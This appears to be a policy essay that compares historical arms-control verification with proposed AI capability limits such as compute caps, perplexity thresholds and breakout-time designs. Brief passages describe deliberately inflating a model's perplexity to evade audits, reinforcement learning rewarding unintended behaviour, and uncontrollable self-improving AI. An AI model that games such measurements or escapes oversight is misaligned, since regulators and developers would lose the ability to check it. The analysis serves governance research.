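Two other theories deal directly with how rivals check on each other, which these explanations do not. Both start from the fact that arms races are expensive. If two states could agree on limits and trust each other to keep them, both would save money.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who come to check for one weapon may also learn where the others are, how the factories work or how weak the defences have become. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They reject the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

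Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the first state will keep to a deal if

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of arming

Success exposes the cheating, because a state with new weapons wants to use them as bargaining power. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state may still detect it. Therefore

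chance of exposure = chance of success + chance of detection × (1 − chance of success)

Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in a given year and costs 2 units, and the deal is worth 20. If success is worth 100, the right-hand side of the first formula is 8, and the watching state has to detect at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success is worth 200, it has to detect 89 percent of them.

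Sometimes a state can detect cheating well enough with its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on these a closed deal. Otherwise the two sides need an open deal, in which the state being watched admits inspectors or hands over information. It must reveal enough for the other state to detect cheating, but it will refuse inspections that reveal so much that the other state would do better to attack or build more weapons of its own. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

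In the model, caps have one advantage over bans. A state that secretly builds ten nuclear weapons gains a great deal if its rival has none, but much less if both already have a hundred. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero.

The theory has been tested on three periods, including the years between the world wars, when governments limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting warships, because nobody could hide one while building it. But a government could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft to military use, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that inspections might have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

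The second case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors away even if he had no weapons to hide, but American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt.

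In the third case, US and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem. Early in the talks on the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

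Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the naval and missile treaties well, but their evidence has weaknesses. The Admiralty expected to notice any large excess in tonnage, yet nobody proved that Japan's *Mogami* class was far over its declared weight. The naval treaties seem to have depended as much on confidence in the monitoring as on how good it was. Officials can also use worries about verification as a pretext for opposing an agreement. Some Americans who opposed a complete nuclear test ban welcomed the difficulty of measuring Soviet tests, so documents that express concern about inspections don't always show what prevented an agreement.

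### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a military drone can look just like a commercial one. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industries use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector checking one weapon will also see many other things.

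Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships. Agreements possible with few or no inspections |
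| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group a "dead zone". States need close inspections to detect cheating on agreements about these technologies, but the inspections would reveal more than they can accept. The only agreement in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

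Space technology became harder to limit in the 1970s. Early satellites had narrow and fairly obvious purposes, but later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Those talks failed, as did further talks in the 1980s.

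Missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spaceflight and for nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their nuclear missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. US intelligence could now tell them apart, and SALT I followed.

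Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to the development of satellite surveillance. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations are compatible, since a difference helps only if someone can see it. But satellites and missile silos spread in the same years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

Vaynman and Volpe tested every technology that met their definition instead of picking examples, so their evidence is stronger than that of most studies in this field. But only two cases are in the most favourable group, and the researchers classified technologies whose history they already knew. The study excludes components and support technologies, so it does not cover export limits on computers and encryption.

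A larger gap is that the theory explains why states reach agreements better than it explains why those agreements end. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties: the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Tanks were no harder to recognise when the conventional forces treaty collapsed than when governments signed it, and battleships were still easy to recognise when Japan left the naval treaties.

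For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. The shogunate's 1610 order took this approach. A farmer could use the same gun against a boar or a neighbour, so the shogunate punished the use of guns in disputes. The drawback is that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

### Missing cases and false ones

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technological restraint is more common than it looks. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but weapons that were never built are usually obscure, if anyone recorded them at all. Even when records survive, later readers tend to assume that the idea would never have worked and that nobody gave up anything of value.

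Maas lists many technologies that people abandoned or never developed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Mechanised sawmills went undeveloped in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

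The argument is convincing, but most of these examples are cancellations or delays, and hardly any are caps. We also can't tell how common restraint is from a list of examples without counting the technologies that people did pursue. The essay's best evidence includes such a count. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas acknowledges that motives for restraint varied and often had more to do with cost or infighting than with danger.

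Some famous successes also did not happen as people describe them. Maas's list includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", but the shogunate licensed guns and never banned them. In 1979 Kirkus Reviews called Japan as Perrin described it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The story appeals to people who want to believe that technology can be controlled.

Enomoto shows how widely the story of Japan's gun control spread. In 2012 Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher in Bonn, awarded Japan "the prize for the most successful gun-control programme" and drew four policy lessons from it, including giving people an emotional or ideological reason to reject guns. Scholars of public health and international relations repeated the story, including some Japanese scholars who had relied on English-language books instead of the work of Japanese historians.

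According to Enomoto, Japan's strict modern gun laws began with the American-led occupation after the Second World War. By March 1946 the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and nearly 900,000 swords. If Japan had really given up its guns three centuries earlier, there would have been far fewer guns to collect.

Missing cases make restraint look rarer than it was and false ones make it look more common, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. False cases also distort ideas about why restraint works, as with Ashkenazi's four lessons, which explained something that had not happened.

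Seven chosen cases cannot settle which explanation is right. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eleven rules can cover at most eleven of those combinations. The cases are also not fully independent, since Nixon and Brezhnev signed the test limit and both of the 1972 missile agreements. These cases are well known because they are dramatic or well documented, so the share that lasted does not show how often caps last in general.

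The 150-kiloton limit is well documented and is good evidence that rivals can keep to a cap without a higher authority to enforce it. But a single case is not enough to estimate how often they would do so again.

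## What carries over to capability thresholds for AI

Governments and AI companies use several kinds of capability threshold, and researchers and company leaders have proposed others. A developer that crosses one of the legal thresholds in force in December 2026 takes on extra duties but can still build more capable models.

| Threshold | What it measures | What happens when a developer reaches it | Status |
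| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations of training compute | Duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents | Law |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations of training compute | Duties such as reporting serious safety incidents | Law |
| Company safety frameworks | Results of dangerous-capability tests | The company must have stronger safeguards | Voluntary |
| International halt | Usually compute or chips | Development stops | Proposed |
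| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other measures | Development stops until safeguards are good enough | Proposed |

The tests in company frameworks come closest to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a simulated biological attack, in which testers ask novices to carry out a core sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Companies state in advance which model abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

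Proposals for an international halt differ mainly in where to stop. Governments could freeze each company at the level it has reached, or let the others catch up with the leader first. They could also cap the number of chips one organisation may hold, or the compute used in one training run.

### The perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies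 obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which developers calculate from a language model's "loss" on text it was not trained on. The model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, measured on its own private code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time this loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1.

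OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, perplexity tracks the intelligence that those techniques depend on. It also reflects both more compute and better algorithms, while a limit on compute alone would miss the better algorithms.

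*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would take four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below its current loss at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later one. The steeper line covers less than a year of models, so the faster rate may not last, but anyone who had chosen a limit in 2025 by extending the old trend would have badly misjudged how soon OpenAI would reach it.

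Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A company under a perplexity limit could put more effort into that stage instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

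Pachocki had anticipated some of this. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), he admits in his essay that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure ignores progress outside pretraining. He also admits that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, or which loss corresponds to which dangerous ability. He had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mostly about how much to rely on perplexity.

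### How fast a compute cap erodes

A cap on training compute would be simpler to write than a cap on perplexity, but it would lose its force quickly. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations erodes as follows:

effective compute under the cap = 10^26 × 6^years

cap that holds capability still = 10^26 ÷ 6^years

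The last column of the table shows an estimate of how many chips a developer would need to reach the shrinking cap in a 90-day training run. The estimate is for chips like Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed.

| Years since the cap was set | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap that holds capability still | Chips needed to reach that lower cap |
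| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years, developers under the fixed cap could do what would once have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. The lower cap would be much harder to enforce, because 900 chips would fit in a single room, while a data centre with 32,000 chips is a conspicuous building with a large power supply.

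The necessary cap depends heavily on the growth rate. Barnett's estimates of that rate range from 3 to 60 times a year, which puts the cap after two years between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^22, a 400-fold difference.

The calculation may also overstate how far the cap must fall. Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) points out that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In one invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer forced to train at a smaller scale would lose some of these gains. If efficiency at that scale improved only threefold a year, the cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

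Even with that allowance, the proxy drifts much faster than in most of the historical cases. A sixfold yearly gain means doubling in less than five months, while fishing power took about 20 years to double and the US export limit on computers took about one year.

The 10^26 threshold may already be too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's article makes the same point. McCandlish added that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, a cap of 10^26 would need to fall that far within about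 15 months.

Some plans for international agreements assume that dangerous training needs huge, easily monitored clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for such plans. One plan would let researchers publish new algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. The correction is fair, but it helps the plans only as long as the strongest models stay above the threshold.

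A perplexity limit would avoid part of this problem. If a better algorithm let a developer reach the same perplexity with a sixth of the compute, nobody would have to revise the limit. But the capabilities it allowed would still grow as companies improved the later stages of training.

### What builds up behind a limit

The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers encouraged navies to build ships of exactly that size. A ceiling on AI capability is less likely to have this effect. The leading companies are already building the most capable models they can, so an agreed maximum would not lead them to build anything more capable than they had planned.

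Some AI developers might stay just below a legal threshold to avoid its duties, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the export rules. The small training runs behind many Claude models are poor evidence of this, because Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. McCandlish expects that lower threshold to affect the company more than most others because he believes its training is more efficient.

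Companies might also hurry to finish their most capable models before a limit took effect, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with large nuclear tests before April 1976. AI companies could do it quietly, since they often have models the public has not seen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) found three unreleased Anthropic models on Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model. A limit that applied only to releases would not cover such models.

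A larger problem arises if the limit bars a company from training a stronger model but lets it keep improving its algorithms. The company then builds up unused progress, which AI researchers call an overhang. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a company that broke the limit could increase its effective compute 36-fold without buying more chips. Larsen et al. warn that somebody could also steal or leak the unused algorithms.

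The interwar pause in battleship building left Britain's shipyards less able to rearm the country. An AI company under a capability ceiling, by contrast, would keep its researchers and chips, and could come out of a pause better prepared to race than when it went in.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and there may be no burst if the limit lasts or rises gradually. They would prefer to restrict work on pretraining algorithms as well, which would address the overhang directly, but regulators would then have to police ideas as well as training runs.

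### Errors in the yardstick

American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields were too high for years because the rock in Kazakhstan differed from the rock in Nevada. Perplexity has a similar problem, because each company measures it on different text. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considers OpenAI's and Anthropic's scales impossible to compare because each company uses its own code. A company with repetitive, tidy code would get a lower perplexity than one with messy code, even if their models were equally good.

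Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, while another divides it into 225 longer tokens and has an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predicted the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 2.5 and 2.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

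These details could matter even within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. An error of 0.05 in the loss would equal about four months of progress at the recent rate and more than two years at the earlier rate.

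Most of this looks easier to fix than the seismic bias was. Larsen and his co-authors think an independent body could fairly easily assemble one dataset and test every leading company's models on it. The superpowers had to wait until 1988 to exchange comparable calibration data, but an evaluator with access to the models could do the equivalent in days.

Deliberate error is harder to deal with. Under a perplexity limit, a company benefits from making its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give a silly example. A model trained never to use the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite even though it might be extremely capable. Anyone would spot that trick, but subtler ones are possible, such as training on data that damages the score in ways auditors cannot easily undo. A navy in the 1930s could hide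 perhaps 30 percent of a cruiser's weight before the ship looked wrong, but there is no physical limit on how much a company can inflate a model's perplexity.

Capability tests are noisy in a different way, because a small trial can leave even a large effect uncertain. Suppose 4 of 20 novices complete a simulated attack without a model's help, and 8 of another 20 do so with it. The success rate doubles, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 8 to plus 48 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points. A company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold could run a small trial and honestly report that the result was inconclusive.

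Training compute is the easiest of these quantities for a developer to count, but outsiders have trouble estimating it. McCandlish said people generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, as the United States had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. In both cases, the party being observed had the figures that would have corrected the error.

### Moving effort into later training

Substitution is probably stronger in AI than under any of the arms treaties, because companies were already moving their effort elsewhere before any limit required it. Kaplan's figures compare three OpenAI models built on pretraining of about the same quality.

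| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |

The figures for o3 come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The index has no natural unit, so it shows which model is more capable but not by what proportion.

Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. This suggests that if companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI might have had to give up GPT-4.5, a larger model, but could have made most of its other progress up to the end of 2025. SALT I's limit on launchers similarly left other kinds of progress unrestricted.

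Since early 2026, better pretraining has again contributed a large part of OpenAI's progress, so a perplexity limit would restrict more now than it would have in 2023. But it may be too late for a limit to restrict enough. Larsen and his co-authors think companies might already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher by further training existing models. That system could then help them build smarter ones despite the limit.

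The substitute might also be worse than what the limit restrained. The naval treaties made aircraft carriers more attractive, but navies would have wanted them anyway, and nobody thought carriers were harder for their crews to control than battleships. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer intended. If a perplexity limit shifted work towards reinforcement learning, the limit could slow AI down and still make the resulting models less safe.

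A limit on total training compute would close this gap because it would cover both stages, although developers could still spend more compute on running a finished model. Combining limits on compute and perplexity with tests of the finished model would leave fewer gaps than using any one of them alone. It would also give companies more definitions to argue over, just as SALT II's definition of a new missile gave the United States and the Soviet Union something to argue over.

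### Rivals outside the agreement

If Chinese companies stayed out, an agreement among American AI companies could weaken as the naval treaties and the encryption limit did. OpenAI's leaders make a similar argument. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people exaggerate this problem by treating AI as an ordinary arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off arming whether or not the other does. AI might differ because a country that builds an uncontrollable system endangers itself too.

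In Carlsmith's illustrative example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its less careful rival gets there first, and 10 percent if both hold back. To compare rushing with holding back, suppose that the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0, and that each has an even chance of winning if both rush.

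| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country does best to match its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and rushing if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, so each side's expectations about the other help decide which one they reach.

The result depends on how willing each country is to share power. If this country valued a shared world at less than about 56, it would do better to rush even if the rival held back, and the situation would become an ordinary arms race. The result also depends on leaders believing in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government that did not take the risk seriously might rush whatever others did.

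AI could be easier to limit than warships in one respect, because an advanced system may endanger the country that builds it. The naval powers had no such reason for restraint, since a Japanese battleship was dangerous only to Japan's enemies. This difference will matter only if the evidence of danger convinces governments that currently have little reason to trust each other.

### Inspectors and trade secrets

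AI is a poor fit for arms control by the standards of Vaynman and Volpe, who found that states rarely manage to limit technologies that have many uses and look the same in civilian and military use. A language model can help a bank find flaws in its own software or help an army attack other people's software. Inspectors need close access to check what a model can do, and that access reveals a great deal.

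According to Larsen and his co-authors, auditors of a perplexity limit would need to read the company's training algorithms, look through its data and perhaps train the model further to draw out abilities the company had hidden. This would expose the secrets a rival would most like to have. An auditor who understands a new training algorithm can remember it after leaving, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw an American missile could not have taken home the factory that made it.

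Less intrusive checks would reveal less. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, and Pachocki and McCandlish each said that the public benefit outweighed the help to competitors. An inspector could confirm how many chips a company has and how much electricity they use without reading any code, much as satellite images could be used to count missile silos without revealing the warheads inside. Those checks work for a compute cap, but they cannot detect better algorithms, so the cap would become less effective as algorithms improved.

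The conflict between inspection and secrecy should be easier to manage within one country than between countries, where no authority could impose inspectors or protect what they learned. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, while OpenAI's essays do not. A government could require such evaluators by law and punish any who leaked. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of regulation. He thinks AI developers should have to justify their safety at least as thoroughly as nuclear power companies or airlines do, and get a neutral party's approval before they proceed.

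### Why some think restraint is feasible

Makers of advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the optics. Countries that want uranium centrifuges can seek parts from Western, Chinese or Russian suppliers, so in this respect chips are easier to control than the materials for a nuclear bomb. Carlsmith considers this supply chain a significant source of leverage over AI.

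Large training runs still need large data centres, even if the minimum is falling. Supporters can also point to past restraint. The 150-kiloton limit lasted without an enforcer, and Maas argues that people forget most of the technologies that societies chose not to pursue. Carlsmith says that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that even limited or temporary restraint could be valuable.

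Sceptics argue that AI differs from most of the historical technologies, first because models can be copied. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can store a copy, and no treaty can get every copy back. Encryption is the closest historical parallel, and the limit on exporting it failed. However, the weights of the best American models are still secret, so governments could restrict those models by controlling a few companies.

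AI is also useful to almost everyone. The governments that signed the naval treaties saved money by not building battleships, which had no civilian customers. A ceiling on AI would reduce companies' revenue and delay medical and scientific benefits, so many more people would have a reason to oppose it. The Tokugawa shogunate avoided a similar conflict by exempting merchant ships from its limit, but a regulator cannot easily exempt a hospital's AI model if the same model can help design a weapon.

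AI can also speed up its own development, because a better model helps researchers build its successor. Uranium enrichment doesn't work this way, since enriching one kilogram does not make the next one easier. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. If yearly efficiency gains rose from sixfold to twelvefold in the second year, the cap needed to hold capability constant would fall to 1.4 × 10^24 after two years, half what it would be if gains stayed sixfold. A regulator would have to lower the cap faster each year to keep capability at the same level.

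Restraint also carries risks, and Carlsmith worries most that an international regime would concentrate power over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A sceptic could accept every argument about chip supply and still consider such a regime too risky. Carlsmith supports trying to build the ability to slow down, but accepts that the trade-offs may sometimes favour continuing.

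### A limit based on breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 takes its design from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. It would set the limit on AI far enough below the dangerous level to give others time to catch a cheat:

breakout time = remaining distance to a dangerous capability ÷ speed at which a cheat could advance

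The dangerous capabilities in this plan include AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can enable biological attacks. The plan aims for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the actual time would probably be at least a year even if the estimate were badly wrong. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold. They could also tighten either limit if somebody leaked a more efficient algorithm.

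A threshold that regulators are expected to keep revising downward handles proxy drift better than a fixed cap. The ABM Treaty's limit on large radars, which were slow to build, rested on similar reasoning. Once a country has enough chips, AI has no obvious component that is as slow to build and as visible.

The plan would be extremely difficult politically. The author believed that AI might be only one or two years from improving itself, which is already shorter than the desired breakout time. Companies would therefore have to reduce existing capabilities as well as cap them, by destroying some of their best models, including GPT-6. Even the Washington treaty, which scrapped many battleships, let each navy keep its strongest ships. Companies also could not undo the open release of weaker models, so the limit could not push rivals below the level of those models.

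### Promising restraint in use

Governments could also limit what they do with AI instead of how capable it becomes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper defines restraint in this narrow sense and does not propose a capability cap. Its aim is to prevent a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gets too far ahead.

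A promise is credible only if breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good. The United States could, for example, make public commitments and risk its reputation if it broke them. But the gains from overwhelming power might outweigh any ordinary penalty, and a future president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. Patell and Guest therefore also examine what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat. They consider the problem very hard if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but more manageable if rivals are unsure, as they probably are.

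Promises about how governments use AI avoid the problem of measuring capability and would let civilian uses continue. The shogunate's 1610 order on village disputes had the same advantages, and the shogunate was strong enough to punish any village that disobeyed. A country that had lost to a much more powerful AI might be unable to enforce such a promise, and the promise would not help with a system that its own developers cannot control.
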